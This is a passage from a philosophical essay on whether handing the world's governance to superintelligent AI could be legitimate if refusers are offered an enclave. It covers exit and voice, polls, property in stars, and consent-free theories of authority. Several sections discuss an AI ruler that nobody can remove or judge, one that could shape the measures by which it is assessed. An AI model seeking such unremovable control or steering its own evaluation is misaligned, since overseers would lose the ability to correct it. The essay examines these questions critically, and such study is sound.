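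His version is useful for sorting refusers' complaints. People whose harvests failed because of an AI's climate policy would have a strong claim to a say. A refuser who was safe on Earth but appalled by what AIs were doing in other galaxies would have a weak claim or none, because the AIs would not be affecting her power to direct her own life. Warren also considers the possibility that an AI-run world might hold no elections for anyone to vote in. He thinks that where serious effects exist and no institution is responsible for them, people should create one, and he counts the Paris climate agreement as a step in that direction.

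### Exit as a kind of power

Warren is also the democratic theorist who has given exit the largest role. In *Voting with Your Feet*, Warren (2011) complains that his colleagues usually dismiss it as something for markets. He argues that the ability to leave is an effective form of power that takes little effort to use, particularly for people nobody listens to. It can make those in charge more responsive and even encourage people to speak up, because a complaint carries more weight from someone who could leave.

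Warren's case begins with the weakness of voice. Somin's argument that a single ballot has tiny power applies to everyone equally, but Warren is more concerned with inequality. In a large society, people need education, time and organisation to make themselves heard, and those who have none of these mostly stay silent. According to *Taking Voice Seriously*, he would therefore like governments to give everyone the choices that rich people already have, for instance through vouchers that parents can spend at any school.

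This is a serious reply to Hirschman, because many of the people who would object to a handover have never had much influence over anything, and "stay and fight" is poor advice for them. For a farm labourer without a meaningful vote, a funded place in a decent enclave might be the most political power anyone has ever offered her.

Warren presents exit as a power that belongs beside votes and voice in a democracy, and his 2017 paper lists it with voting, protest, association and advocacy. He does not support the idea that people who can leave no longer need the other powers. The benefits he expects from exit also depend on those in charge having something to lose. A school funded by vouchers has to respond when parents leave because it loses money. An AI that needs neither taxes nor workers would not be under that pressure.

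*Taking Voice Seriously* adds a further doubt by arguing that people also become powerful when they can't leave at all. It discusses a mathematical model by the political scientists William Clark, Matt Golder and Sona Golder, in which citizens get their way only if they are able to leave and the government needs them to stay. Their example is Sweden's Wallenberg family, which controlled 40 percent of the country's stock market. Governments kept taxes on invested capital low without the family having to ask. The article accepts that this happens, but gives the example of a dictator who makes water five times as expensive. Nobody can do without water, so people who would normally keep quiet may revolt together, and the dictator can see from the first signs of a revolt that he has gone too far.

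Rulers have to worry about losing people when leaving is very easy, and about rebellion when it is impossible. Between these extremes, leaving is too hard to be much of a threat but still draws away the people who would have led the resistance, so rulers may face neither pressure. A single distant enclave, open to anyone willing to give up her old life, would fall somewhere in this middle range.

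Refusers would also need voice to get a decent exit. Hirschman's essay on East Germany mentions the historian Rebecca Scott's work on Cuba, where an 1880 statute required slave owners to pay and treat their slaves according to certain rules. Many slaves, with help from abolitionists, brought charges against owners who broke the rules, and won their freedom that way instead of running away. Scott calls this "voice in pursuit of exit". People who wanted an enclave with good land, firm guarantees and a way back would likewise have to bargain for it before the handover, while others still needed their cooperation.

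### What the public has said

Opinion surveys are the closest the public has come so far to having a say on superintelligence. According to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*, a group that included Prince Harry, Steve Bannon and Susan Rice signed a statement in October 2025 calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and there was "strong public buy-in". The signatories did not ask for every person's consent.

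Polls suggest that such support is some way off in the United States. Transformer reports that 30 percent of Americans think nobody should ever develop superhuman AI. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, two-thirds of US adults put the chance of "significant harm to humanity" at 61 percent or more if developers build advanced AI without proper safeguards. The institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* also reports that 49 percent expected superhuman AI within five years.

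Surveys from 2026 support the same conclusion, with some complications. In a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, reported in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), 64 percent of adults said AI was developing "too fast", 27 percent "about right" and 8 percent "too slow". About eight in ten called it "extremely" or "very" important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73 percent were concerned that AI could threaten human survival, though Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at the university, said that Americans worried much more about people using AI to harm others. Someone whose main fear is other people might not entirely oppose giving an AI more control.

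Poll results on AI depend heavily on the choices offered. Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, reports that over half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) found that voters preferred required safeguards to either a ban or no regulation. The institute surveyed 1,007 likely voters from opt-in online panels on 10 and 11 June and weighted the answers to match the electorate, with a margin of error of 4.2 points. Most of its policy questions made respondents choose between an option and the strongest objection to it. These results don't necessarily conflict, since a voter can dislike what the companies are doing and still prefer strict rules to a ban.

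None of these answers amounts to giving or refusing consent, which each person has to do for herself. If 95 percent of patients told a pollster that they would accept a certain operation, a surgeon would still have to ask each one before operating. The American public, about 4 percent of humanity, also could not accept a handover for everyone else. The questions were about how fast to build AI and how to regulate it, not about who should govern the world once it exists. Some people may have meant by "human control" only that an AI shouldn't get out of control, and they might be content for a well-behaved one to manage the economy.

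The surveys are more useful as evidence about people who stay. Suppose a handover took place soon, an enclave opened, and 95 percent of Americans remained where they were. Under premise 2, all of them would have agreed to AI rule. But if about 80 percent had recently told pollsters that human control was very important, a more natural explanation would be that many of them had found it too hard to leave. The 30 percent who think nobody should ever build superhuman AI amount to around 80 million American adults, which also gives some idea of how large an enclave might have to be. Some of them would no doubt drop their opposition after seeing what the technology could do, and other people would come to oppose it for the same reason.

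The Associated Press poll also points to a problem with relying on voice. Sixty-seven percent of adults disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI, but few thought that either main party had an advantage on the issue. Voters who want humans to stay in charge may therefore not know whom to vote for.

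## The objection that most of the world is still taken

Even if the earlier objections were fully met, a person who opted out could still lose any say over most of the universe. Suppose she keeps her home and her town, and has a vote on anything the AI does to the climate. Under the compromise in which humans keep the solar system, AIs would still decide what happens around almost every other star. She never agreed to that, and those who did were giving away stars they didn't own.

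The argument from a way out has three premises, all about authority over people. It needs one more, about things:

4. Whatever the AI receives belonged to the people who agreed to hand it over.

This can be true of a supporter's savings or a town's waterworks, but it is much less obvious for the Moon or the sunlight that misses the Earth. Suppose four sisters inherit an orchard and three want to give it to a stranger. They can give him their three quarters, but they can't leave the fourth sister with only one tree, even if she is free to go and live under it.

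Taking the stars also raises a problem for premise 1, that authority requires consent. Owning something includes the right to keep other people off it. If the AI came to own every star but one, everyone in the enclave would have a duty to stay away from the rest, and none of them would have accepted that duty.

### Leaving without a share

Canadian courts have had to decide what people may take with them when they leave a community. Hutterites are Christians who farm in colonies and hold their property in common. In the 1960s a colony in Manitoba expelled several men who had joined another church. The men sued for a share of the farm they had worked on, and in *Hofer v. Hofer* (1970) the Supreme Court of Canada ruled that they would get nothing. Under the colony's articles, everything belonged to the colony, and anyone who left or was expelled gave up all claim to it. The one dissenting judge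 objected that Hutterites could not change their religion without abandoning everything, down to their clothes.

Five years later, the Court of Appeal followed that ruling in a tax case, *Wipf v. The Queen* (1975). It held that officials could not tax colony members on equal shares of the profits, because the members had no right to the profits, only to their keep. Alexi's *The colony is entitled to a call for expulsion* quotes a judgment about another colony, in which the court held that people whose membership has validly ended must leave the land.

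An enclave would treat refusers much as the Hutterites treated their members, giving them a living, perhaps a very good one, but no share of the property. The Hutterites had a better case for this than supporters of a handover would, because their members had accepted the colony's rules and the colony had bought the land and built the barns. By contrast, nobody built the Milky Way, and refusers have never signed away their claim to it.

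### Taking what nobody owns

Locke saw that people could not wait for universal consent before they took anything. In the *Second Treatise*, he writes that if an apple picker had needed the permission of all mankind, "man had starved, notwithstanding the plenty God had given him." He argues that people own their labour and come to own unclaimed things by mixing their labour with them, provided they leave "enough, and as good" for others, a condition known as the Lockean proviso. A man who takes a long drink from a river easily meets this condition, because he leaves his neighbours the whole river. Locke adds that nobody may take more than they can use before it spoils.

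One star would meet half of the proviso, because it is enough by any present standard but not as good as billions of stars.

It is also unclear how much anyone could acquire by getting there first. Nozick asks whether an astronaut who clears a patch of ground on Mars would own the patch, the planet or the whole uninhabited universe. The same question would arise for a company whose robot landed on one rock near a distant star.

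Nozick rejects the strict reading of the proviso because he thinks it would forbid all private property in land once land runs out. If settlers take farms one after another until none is left for Zoe, then Yusuf, who takes the last farm, breaks the proviso by leaving her nothing as good. That means Xenia, who comes just before him, leaves him no farm he is permitted to take, so she breaks it too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier settler, back to the first.

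Nozick therefore requires only that taking something leave nobody worse off than if it had stayed open to everyone, and the taker can meet this condition by paying compensation. The owner of the only waterhole in a desert still can't charge whatever he likes. But a researcher who makes a new drug from common chemicals can, because people who can't afford it are no worse off than before he invented it.

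AI developers might compare themselves to Nozick's researcher, since without their systems nobody might ever reach the stars. But the researcher leaves plenty of chemicals for other inventors, whereas a handover would take nearly all the raw material there is. Whether it passed Nozick's test would depend on what people would have managed without it. Refusers would lose nothing if people would never have left the solar system, but their descendants would be worse off if people would have reached other stars in a thousand or ten thousand years.

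G. A. Cohen thought this test too easy to pass, because it compares the taking with only one alternative, leaving the land open. Suppose Ann and Ben each gather ten bushels a year on open land. Ann fences all of it, organises the work and pays Ben eleven bushels a year. Ben has more than before, so the taking passes Nozick's test. But Ben might have fenced the land himself and paid Ann eleven, or the two might have agreed on a partnership. He lost those chances only because Ann acted first, and he now works under her orders.

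Elsewhere in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick discusses people in a similar position to refusers. His minimal state grows out of a private protection agency that most people in a region have joined, and he calls those who haven't joined "independents". The agency may stop independents from using risky methods to enforce their rights against its clients, but it must compensate them for the resulting disadvantages, usually by protecting them. He compares this to forbidding someone with epilepsy to drive. The ban makes other people safer, so they should help with the cost of getting around without a car.

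By the same principle, an AI that stopped people in an enclave from building a rival AI would owe them compensation. A star and a reliable defence might well be enough, because Nozick requires compensation only for the disadvantage, not a share of the gains. But his principle is about dangerous activities, and living near a distant star is not dangerous in itself. Compensation also replaces the independents' agreement in his theory, so anyone who relies on it to justify the handover is no longer claiming that everybody consented.

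### Equal shares and common ownership

Other philosophers agree with Locke that people own themselves but think everyone has an equal claim to the natural world. In *An Essay on Rights* (1994), Hillel Steiner argues that anyone who takes more than an equal share of natural resources owes the value of the excess to the people left with less. He would collect these payments in a global fund and divide it equally. On his view, the AI's supporters could keep the refusers' stars if they paid the full rent on them, which might be small for a star nobody could reach for 50,000 years.

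In *Libertarianism without Inequality* (2003), Michael Otsuka argues that a person may take unowned resources only if everyone else can still take an equally advantageous share, meaning one that gives them the same opportunity for a good life. Someone with a disability might therefore need a larger share. But because Otsuka equalises opportunity, choosing to do without AI would not entitle refusers to extra stars. He also holds that legitimate government rests on free consent given against a background of equal shares. This view is close to the argument from a way out, including premise 4.

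The idea that humanity owns the world in common goes back to the seventeenth-century Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius, and Mathias Risse defends a version of it in *On Global Justice* (2012). Common ownership of this kind is like a village pasture, where every villager may graze animals but none owns a particular strip or can demand a fixed fraction of the grass. Risse thinks co-ownership of the Earth entitles each person to the opportunity to meet their basic needs, but not to an equal portion, so if his view extends to space, one star would satisfy it.

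Joint ownership is much stricter, because each owner needs the permission of all the others before using anything. It would let anyone veto the whole handover. As Cohen pointed out, it would also make self-ownership of little use, since people could do almost nothing without permission.

### The law of outer space

The nearest thing to an agreed answer is *The 1967 Outer Space Treaty* (1967), which diplomats wrote with the Moon in mind. Under Article I, states must explore and use space "for the benefit and in the interests of all countries", however rich or poor, and space is "the province of all mankind". All states may use it on equal terms, with free access to every part of the Moon and other celestial bodies. Article II forbids "national appropriation" by claim of sovereignty, use, occupation or any other means.

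These rules treat space like the village pasture. Everyone may use it, and no country may fence it off. A handover that assigned nearly all of space to AI systems would be hard to reconcile with either article, and so would an enclave that reserved a whole solar system for refusers.

But the treaty has gaps. Lawyers still disagree about what the duty to benefit all countries requires, and *For the Benefit of All Peoples* (Töpfer, 2026) attempts a comprehensive interpretation. A state can also withdraw with a year's notice. And the treaty doesn't clearly prevent people from owning what they dig up. *Property and sovereignty in space* describes an American law that lets citizens own and sell minerals they collect in space, though the treaty bars their government from claiming the ground. The usual comparison is with fishing, since a crew can own its catch without owning the sea. But the comparison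 fails if a machine can mine a planet until nothing is left, because that would take the whole planet without anyone claiming it.

For now, most deals in pieces of the Moon are very small. Reason's *Space Is an Opportunity To Rethink Property Rights* mentions a lunar rock on sale in Cambridge, England, for just under $40,000. An impact had knocked the rock off the Moon, so nobody had gone there to take it. The article compares buying it to a vegetarian making an exception for roadkill.

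### One star or ten billion

The Earth receives very little of the Sun's light. Sunlight spreads over a sphere whose radius is d, the distance from the Sun to the Earth, and the Earth blocks a disc whose radius is R, its own radius. The fraction it receives is therefore

πR² / 4πd² = (6,371 km / 299,200,000 km)² ≈ 1 / 2.2 billion.

The offer is very generous by present standards. Nearly everything people have ever done has depended on the small fraction of the Sun's output that reaches Earth. The Sun's whole output is about 20 trillion times the power humanity uses now. If 5 percent of the world's 8 billion people refused the handover and shared one star like the Sun, each of the 400 million could in principle use more than five times the sunlight that reaches the entire Earth.

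The Milky Way has perhaps 200 billion stars. An equal division would give each person 25 of them, and the refusers 10 billion in total. With only the Sun, they would get one ten-billionth of their share. The Sun is brighter than most stars, so it would be fairer to count light, but even then their share would equal more than a billion Suns.

| How to divide the Milky Way | Refusers' part, in stars |
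|---|---|
| Enough for their present use of energy | About one 400-trillionth of a star like the Sun |
| The enclave, if it has one star | 1 |
| Equally among 200 countries, if refusers form one of them | 1 billion |
| By present wealth, if refusers own 1 percent of it | 2 billion |
| Equally among everyone alive | 10 billion |

Dividing the stars by wealth would extend today's inequalities across the galaxy. *If the stars were given out today* calculates the shares using a lower estimate of 100 billion stars. Each star would cost about $4,500. Elon Musk would get about 100 million stars, while the 39.5 percent of people with less than $10,000 would average about a sixth of a star each.

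Dividing by country also produces odd results, though it sounds fairer and fits the treaty's wording. Foresight Institute's *Space Development Property Rights Legal Considerations* criticises governments for dividing up radio bands for global communication in a way that gave small nations large allotments they could sell. If each country got a billion stars, there would be about 100,000 for each citizen of Tuvalu and less than one for each citizen of India.

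Even "equally among everyone" leaves open who counts. Bentham's Bulldog cites an estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that there could one day be a quadrillion times as many digital minds as humans, but warns readers not to take the number literally. If all those minds had equal claims, the refusers' share of the reachable universe would shrink by that factor, from about 100 billion billion stars to 100,000.

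That would be a good answer to refusers if the minds already existed, but it is weaker if the people who want the stars create them afterwards. If three brothers share a farm and one has eleven children, the other two don't lose any of their land. Nor should other people lose any of their share when someone makes a million copies of himself and asks for a million shares.

### Better off than before, and still robbed

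Whether one star is a gift to refusers or a theft from them depends on the baseline. They gain enormously compared with what they hold today, but lose almost everything compared with an equal claim. Suppose a woman rents a room, and it turns out that her grandmother left her a twentieth of the street. The other heirs take the street and let her have the room for nothing. She is richer than she was before, even though the other heirs have robbed her of most of her inheritance.

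This baseline serves a different purpose from Klosko's, which was meant to show whether a demand for agreement is coercive. *Sanctuary for Humans* comes close to passing Klosko's test, but it does badly against this baseline if people also had a claim to the rest of the universe, because being left alone at home does not compensate them for losing that claim.

A supporter of the handover may doubt that anybody has a claim to a star they have never heard of. That doubt is reasonable, but it applies equally to the supporters, who didn't make the stars either. Building the ships that reach a star gives them a strong claim to the ships and to whatever they make there, but not obviously to the star itself. The nineteenth-century economist Henry George made the same distinction about land. He thought people should keep what they produce, but that the value of the land itself belonged to everyone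 and should go to the public through a tax.

*Georgism in Space* (Harsimony, 2022) applies George's idea to asteroids. Since nobody could monitor millions of them, governments could tax only the largest mining operations or auction only the largest asteroids. This would let people who want to use space do so, while those who stayed at home would still receive something for what they gave up.

The two baselines lead to such different answers because nearly everything at stake is still unclaimed, so the refusers' equal share would be worth far more than what they have. *How to Make the Future Better* warns that whoever grabs the solar system's unowned resources could make a temporary lead permanent.

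### Wanting little and owning little

People who opt out might not mind that most of the world is still taken, if Bentham's Bulldog is right that most people care little about distant galaxies. Few people have ever planned to use a star, and a family that wants a quiet life near its relatives would gain nothing from having 25 stars.

But if people care so little about their shares, they should be willing to sell them cheaply. That may justify buying the shares at a low price, but it can't justify taking them without their owners' consent. If a man keeps a painting in his attic and never looks at it, he may gladly accept his neighbour's offer of $50. The neighbour still can't take the painting without his agreement, even if he leaves $50 for it.

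The sale also lets the owner bargain. If the painting turns out to be worth a million dollars to the neighbour, $50 is no longer obviously fair. Refusers would have something that the AI's supporters want very much, so the supporters might offer better medicine, stronger guarantees or a right to return in exchange. An owner could also attach conditions. Someone with no use for a star may still insist that nobody there creates minds in order to make them suffer.

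Locke's rule about waste gives the supporters a better argument. Stars burn whether or not anyone uses them, so a refuser who held 25 and never touched them would be letting them spoil. By Locke's reasoning, other people might then be free to use them. But the stars would return to the common stock, where everyone could compete for them under the proviso again, and would not become the AI's for ever.

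Governments sometimes take property from unwilling owners, for instance to build a railway. They usually must have a public purpose and pay a fair price, and the owner can contest both in court. An AI could offer to follow the same procedure. But a government can force a sale only because it already has authority over the owner, and a person who refuses AI rule denies that the AI has such authority.

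### A claim that each person can sell

One way to meet premise 4 is to give everyone a share before any handover. In *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 by Daniel Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project, each person receives a ticket to roughly one ten-billionth of the reachable universe. Scott Alexander, who did some of the writing, says in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the team moved this material out of the main text because they worried that descriptions of galaxy auctions would put off policymakers in Washington.

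Tickets would greatly strengthen the argument that a right to opt out makes the handover legitimate, because the AI would receive only what people had chosen to give it. Supporters could give it their tickets, and refusers could keep or sell theirs. If the 400 million refusers pooled their tickets, they would hold 4 percent of the reachable universe, or 800 million of its 20 billion galaxies.

The main worry is that people would sell their galaxies too soon. *AI 2040* allows trade, and its epilogue accepts that the rich may buy up other people's galaxies. *Contra AI 2040 on Permanent Inequality* compares this with Russia after the fall of communism, when ordinary people received shares in state companies and mostly sold them cheaply. Within a decade, a few owners controlled much of the economy.

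There is probably enough money on Earth to buy more than a small minority of the tickets, though UmamiCuboid, a commenter on the scenario, doubts it. The world's wealth is about $450 trillion, or $56,000 per person, so nobody could buy every ticket at a high price. But about 3.2 billion people have less than $10,000 each, and average only about $700. An offer of $5,000 each would tempt many of them, and buying all their tickets at that price would cost $16 trillion, less than 4 percent of the world's wealth.

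The danger would be smaller in the world that *AI 2040* describes, where everyone's income reaches $1.6 million a year by 2035, because people that rich could afford to wait for a good price. Tickets handed out before people had such an income would be much more likely to end up in a few hands, because some owners might have to sell, like the parent in Tegmark's example who sells a field to save a sick child.

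*Contra AI 2040* would prevent this by banning sales, loans against the ticket and thousand-year leases. The law already stops people from selling their organs or signing away their Social Security benefits. Under the ban, people could let an AI manage their stars and later change their minds, but they couldn't give it a star permanently, so a handover would be more like lending power than giving it away.

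A share might also pay its owner without giving her any control. *Splitting the Sun Equally* proposes that each person own one nine-billionth of the Sun's output, which is about a quarter of all the light that reaches the Earth. Anyone who collected more than their share would have to rent the extra through a central market that automatically chose the cheapest share available. This would suit people who mainly wanted an income. A refuser who objected to how the AI used her sunlight could ask a very high price, but the AI could rent from other people instead.

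Epoch AI's *Controlling the Capital After AGI* similarly distinguishes giving people income from giving them capital, which can carry votes. In the most extreme version, each citizen would own particular machines, with a switch to shut them down or destroy them. These switches would give refusers real power over the AI's world, but would also let one angry owner do a great deal of damage.

Any such system needs an enforcer. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) points out that a galaxy might not learn of an invasion in a neighbouring galaxy for millions of years, so punishment afterwards would be useless. It proposes that every probe leaving the solar system carry a superintelligent guard. The guard would stop people from seizing other people's stars and otherwise let them govern themselves. It would stay stronger than anyone in the colony it travelled with, and it might have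 to watch every large factory.

A refuser who moved to her own star would then still live under an AI, contrary to premise 3, even if its rules were few and sensible. The people who made the proposal say they would probably oppose it without strong guarantees that the guard would enforce only a narrow code. *On Owning Galaxies* is a debate about whether property rights would survive advanced AI. If they did not, the tickets would be worthless.

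### What the descendants could become

A fixed share also limits what refusers' descendants could become. People who want an ordinary human life need very little energy, but their great-grandchildren may want to live for a million years, or to think in ways that use far more energy than a human brain does. One star can supply only so much. If other beings had already taken everything else, the people in the enclave could not catch up with them through talent or effort.

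More stars would also allow longer lives. The Sun has about five billion years left, while the smallest stars can burn for trillions. *Contra AI 2040* argues that inequality in space therefore differs from inequality in luxuries. A second mansion adds little to a life, but usable energy can keep a mind running, so someone with a thousand galaxies could live roughly a thousand times as long as someone with one.

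If the refusers' energy use grew by 1 percent a year, they would reach their limit fairly soon under either division. They would need the Sun's whole output in about 3,400 years, and ten billion stars like the Sun would last them only about another 2,300. The larger share matters more to people who stop growing and want to last, or who want a few of their number to become something much greater.

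The founders of an enclave might sincerely want neither. But if Locke was right that parents can't bind their children, it is hard to see how the founders could give up their children's claim to the stars. Their descendants would need some part of the universe that nobody had yet assigned.

*AI 2040* considers distributing a tenth of space now, a tenth in a century, a tenth in a millennium and so on. *Contra AI 2040* suggests assigning everything within 1,000 light-years first and leaving each more distant shell to a later contest or civic process. Waiting would also give people time to learn what they were dividing. *Carving Up the Future* notes that Spain and Portugal agreed on a line dividing the non-Christian world between them within 15 months of Columbus's return in 1493. At the time, they had no maps of the Americas and Columbus still believed he had reached Asia.

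Delay would hurt refusers, however, because whoever held the first shell would have centuries to grow stronger before the next one came up. Unless the rules accounted for this, a small human community around one star would enter each later contest at a greater disadvantage than the last.

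## Views on which an opt-out is beside the point

Premise 1, that authority over a person requires her consent, has mostly gone unchallenged in the disputes about exits, votes and stars. Some supporters of a handover reject it because they think a ruler who decides well enough needs nobody's permission. Some opponents think consent isn't enough, because people can't give up governing themselves even if they want to. If either group is right, a better enclave would not settle whether the handover was legitimate.

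### Good decisions as a title to rule

On an outcome-based theory of legitimacy, a government has the right to rule if it rules well, or at least better than anyone else would. Bentham's Bulldog uses this idea to argue for a handover, starting from the claim that AI systems could make much better decisions than people. Humans did not evolve to be good, but developers can try to make AIs compassionate and honest. AIs could also be far cleverer than people, and could respond in time to threats that develop faster than any cabinet could convene.

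He doubts that giving human leaders AI advisers would be enough. Almost every past society did things that now look monstrous, and it would be suspicious if the present one were an exception. Its worst mistakes, which he suspects include ignoring the suffering of wild animals, are probably ones that people don't want to correct. A human government would therefore overrule its advisers just when their advice mattered most. He compares a human veto to letting a beginner overrule the moves of the chess champion Magnus Carlsen.

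But a beginner who can't follow Carlsen's moves can still see that he wins, whereas ethics has no clear result that shows who is right. Bentham's Bulldog, in *Can AI do philosophy?*, accepts that answers to philosophical questions generally can't be verified, though he thinks AI has a decent chance of finding them. Before any handover, he would survey philosophers on whether AIs had surpassed them, and let AIs prove themselves on something smaller, such as running a company. Running a company well would be good evidence of competence, but it wouldn't show whether the AI was right about wild animals.

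He also argues that humans who kept all the power might neglect digital minds as they have neglected animals, and that nearly all the minds that ever exist may be digital. If Bostrom's figure of a quadrillion digital minds for every human is right, even a 1 in 100,000 chance that AI rule would save them from mistreatment would mean an expected ten billion beneficiaries for each person who lost a say.

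Supporters of this argument can use premise 1 against the refusers. If authority requires consent, humans have no authority over digital minds that never agreed to human rule. A refuser might answer that nobody has to create so many of them, and that a company able to copy a mind a billion times, along with its political opinions, could win any election. She might add that the law protects children from cruelty without letting them govern. But that protection depends on the goodwill of adults, and Bentham's Bulldog worries that digital minds would likewise depend on the goodwill of humans, though he is asking humans to depend on the goodwill of AIs in the same way.

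Finally, he suggests that democratic participation may matter only for its results. Citizens already leave most decisions to elected representatives, and few people object that children can't vote. No one thinks that people who know nothing about cancer must have a say in which treatments researchers develop. If having a say matters more than he supposes, a wise AI would probably notice and let people have it.

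These examples are not enough to support his argument. Children get the vote when they grow up, but humans would never become the equals of a superintelligence. Researchers choose which cancer drugs to develop, but patients may still refuse them.

### Serving the reasons people already have

Joseph Raz, who thought that autonomy requires an adequate range of options, also gave the best-known account of how authority could be legitimate without consent. In *The Problem of Authority*, he argues that subjecting one person's will to another's can be justified only if the authority helps people do what they already have reason to do. He calls this the service conception.

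Kirby (2017), in *The Service Conception*, sets out the conditions, which a ship's captain entering a strange harbour can illustrate. She already has reason to keep her ship off the rocks, and she will do it better by following the local pilot's orders than by using her own judgment. The pilot must base his orders on the reasons that apply to her, such as the tide and the rocks, and not on his brother's need for salvage work. It must also be a matter where getting the right answer is more important than deciding for oneself. The pilot has no authority over whom the captain marries, even if he would choose better than she would. (Raz calls this last requirement an independence condition, but it has nothing to do with Klosko's.)

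Consent matters very little in this theory. If the pilot meets the conditions, his orders bind the captain whether or not she has agreed to follow them, and if he is drunk, her agreement doesn't make them binding. According to Kirby, consent can at most make the difference for an authority that would otherwise fall just short. An AI might therefore have authority over someone who refused it and lack authority over someone who agreed to it.

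Bentham's Bulldog gives an example that fits this theory well. Someone is about to drink a liquid without knowing that it contains poison. She has a reason not to drink it, because she wouldn't want to if she knew more. He infers that people have reason to pursue whatever they would want after deeper reflection. Raz also holds that people can have reasons they don't know about. An AI that knew all of people's reasons would seem to be a perfect guide in every area of life.

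Raz's theory doesn't go that far. He thinks people partly create their own reasons, by taking up projects and forming attachments that then matter to them. An AI might therefore have authority over the dose of a drug or the maintenance of a dam, but not over what sort of place a town should try to be. Raz also thinks authority varies with the person and the subject. In *The Morality of Freedom*, he says that an expert pharmacologist may not be under the government's authority on the safety of drugs. An AI would have to earn its authority separately in each field, and perhaps over each person, rather than receive authority over everything at once.

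Another question is whether an authority's subjects must be able to know that it serves them. Kirby quotes a 2006 passage in which Raz says that "to exist authorities must be knowable", but argues that other parts of Raz's work imply the opposite and that Raz has to choose. If subjects must be able to find out, the AI has no right to rule until someone who refuses its rule could establish, by reasonable inquiry, that it would guide her better than she could guide herself. Otherwise, an AI could have rightful authority over people who had no way to tell it from a tyrant that only appeared to serve them.

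In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) doubts that people could conduct such an inquiry into a superintelligence. Legislators can judge a central bank by comparing inflation with the target. But a superintelligence might change the world so much that nobody could say what would have happened without it. It could also foresee and shape the measures by which people judged it. To check whether those measures still measured anything valuable, people would need abilities that only the AI had. Rost nevertheless considers the appeal to good outcomes the best case for AI government, and thinks Raz offers the most promising way to make it.

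### Being right and being in charge

The American philosopher David Estlund accepts that some people know better than others how to govern, but denies that this gives them the right to do it. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), he replies to a would-be ruler, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He calls inferring authority from expertise the expert/boss fallacy. He holds that a justification for political power must be acceptable to every reasonable point of view, and that reasonable people disagree about who the wise are.

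Rost finds the same distinction in a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered a commercial program that predicts whether offenders will commit further crimes. The court allowed judges to consult the program, with written warnings about its limitations, but not to let it determine a sentence, and even perfect predictions would not have given it the authority to do so.

Estlund's view differs from Simmons's view that legitimacy needs consent. He thinks democracy has authority partly because it tends to decide better than chance. He also thinks a refusal to consent sometimes doesn't count. In his example, a plane has crashed, and a flight attendant who is helping the injured orders an able-bodied passenger to follow her instructions. The passenger would be wrong to refuse, so refusing doesn't free him from her authority. Estlund calls this normative consent.

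A supporter of the handover could use this idea to argue that if an AI could end disease and prevent wars, refusing its rule might be as wrong as refusing to help the flight attendant, and the refusers' lack of consent would then be void. But the attendant needs obedience only for an hour or so, in an emergency that everyone can see. It might well be wrong to disobey an AI's quarantine orders during a plague, but it doesn't follow that it would be wrong to refuse to be ruled by it permanently.

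Somebody would also have to choose the AI's values, or at least decide what counts as good moral reflection. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, ask what might be wrong with leaving this to experts. It might give some people illegitimate authority over others, or let them coerce others illegitimately. They find the objection about coercion more promising, but point out that it works only if an AI's values can coerce its users. That is hard to show for a chatbot, but it would be easy to show for an AI that ran the courts and the police.

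*Lecture I* (2024), on what it calls the "Algorithmic City", asks what basis AI companies could have for considering themselves democratically authorised to build such systems at all. Offering an enclave afterwards would not answer that question, since the builders would already have made the decision for everyone.

### A representative whom nobody can remove

The comparison with elected representatives is partly right. Citizens of a democracy don't make most of its decisions and wouldn't understand many of them. If it were always wrong to live under decisions made by someone better informed, every parliament would be illegitimate.

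Voters choose their representatives for a limited time and can remove them. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) argues that legitimacy depends on this kind of conditional authorisation among people who are roughly equal. With a superintelligence, the authorisation would become unconditional, because nobody would feel qualified to resist its judgment.

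A podcast from Forethought discusses the closest match to ordinary politics, an elected "President Claude". If such a president served four-year terms and a court could remove it, the comparison to ordinary politics would be fairly good, although voters would have to assess a candidate that might be better than any human at persuading them. If no one could ever remove it, electing it would be like electing a king.

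Bentham's Bulldog would ideally make an early handover reversible, through a legal process like a constitutional convention. This is hard to reconcile with his remarks about Carlsen. The power to take back control is a veto, and people would be most tempted to use it when the AI told them something they hated to hear. Another question raised on the podcast is whether we should instead "tie ourselves to the mast". Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. The crew untied him once the ship had passed, but an irreversible handover would allow no such release.

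Even a reversible handover might not stay reversible. Rost argues that the checks on human institutions work because one can fail while the others still work. A central bank may explain itself badly, but legislators can still question its governor and eventually appoint another. All of these checks depend on somebody outside the bank being able to judge its work. If nobody could judge the AI's work, they would all weaken at once, and the right to remove it might remain in the constitution long after anyone could use it.

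### Selling one's freedom

John Stuart Mill judged governments by their results, but he thought people should not be able to agree to become slaves. In *On Liberty* (1859), he argues that society normally leaves people's voluntary choices alone out of respect for their liberty, and because what a man chooses is probably at least bearable to him. But a man who sells himself into slavery will make no free choices after that. Mill writes that "it is not freedom, to be allowed to alienate his freedom", so respect for the man's liberty can't be a reason to uphold the contract.

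Locke, who supplied premise 1, also rejected contracts to become a slave. He held that nobody has unlimited power over their own life, so nobody can give that power to someone else. Anyone who thinks consent can justify anything would side instead with Nozick, who would have allowed people to sell themselves into slavery.

Mill's argument against selling oneself into slavery applies to a handover because the handover is permanent. He accepts that people have to limit their freedom all the time, through jobs and marriages for instance, but he objects to giving up all future use of it. In other respects, life under a benevolent AI would not be much like slavery. The AI's subjects might choose their own work, religion and friends. They would lose their say in government, but so does a woman who moves from a democracy to an absolute monarchy, and few people would say she has sold herself into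 slavery.

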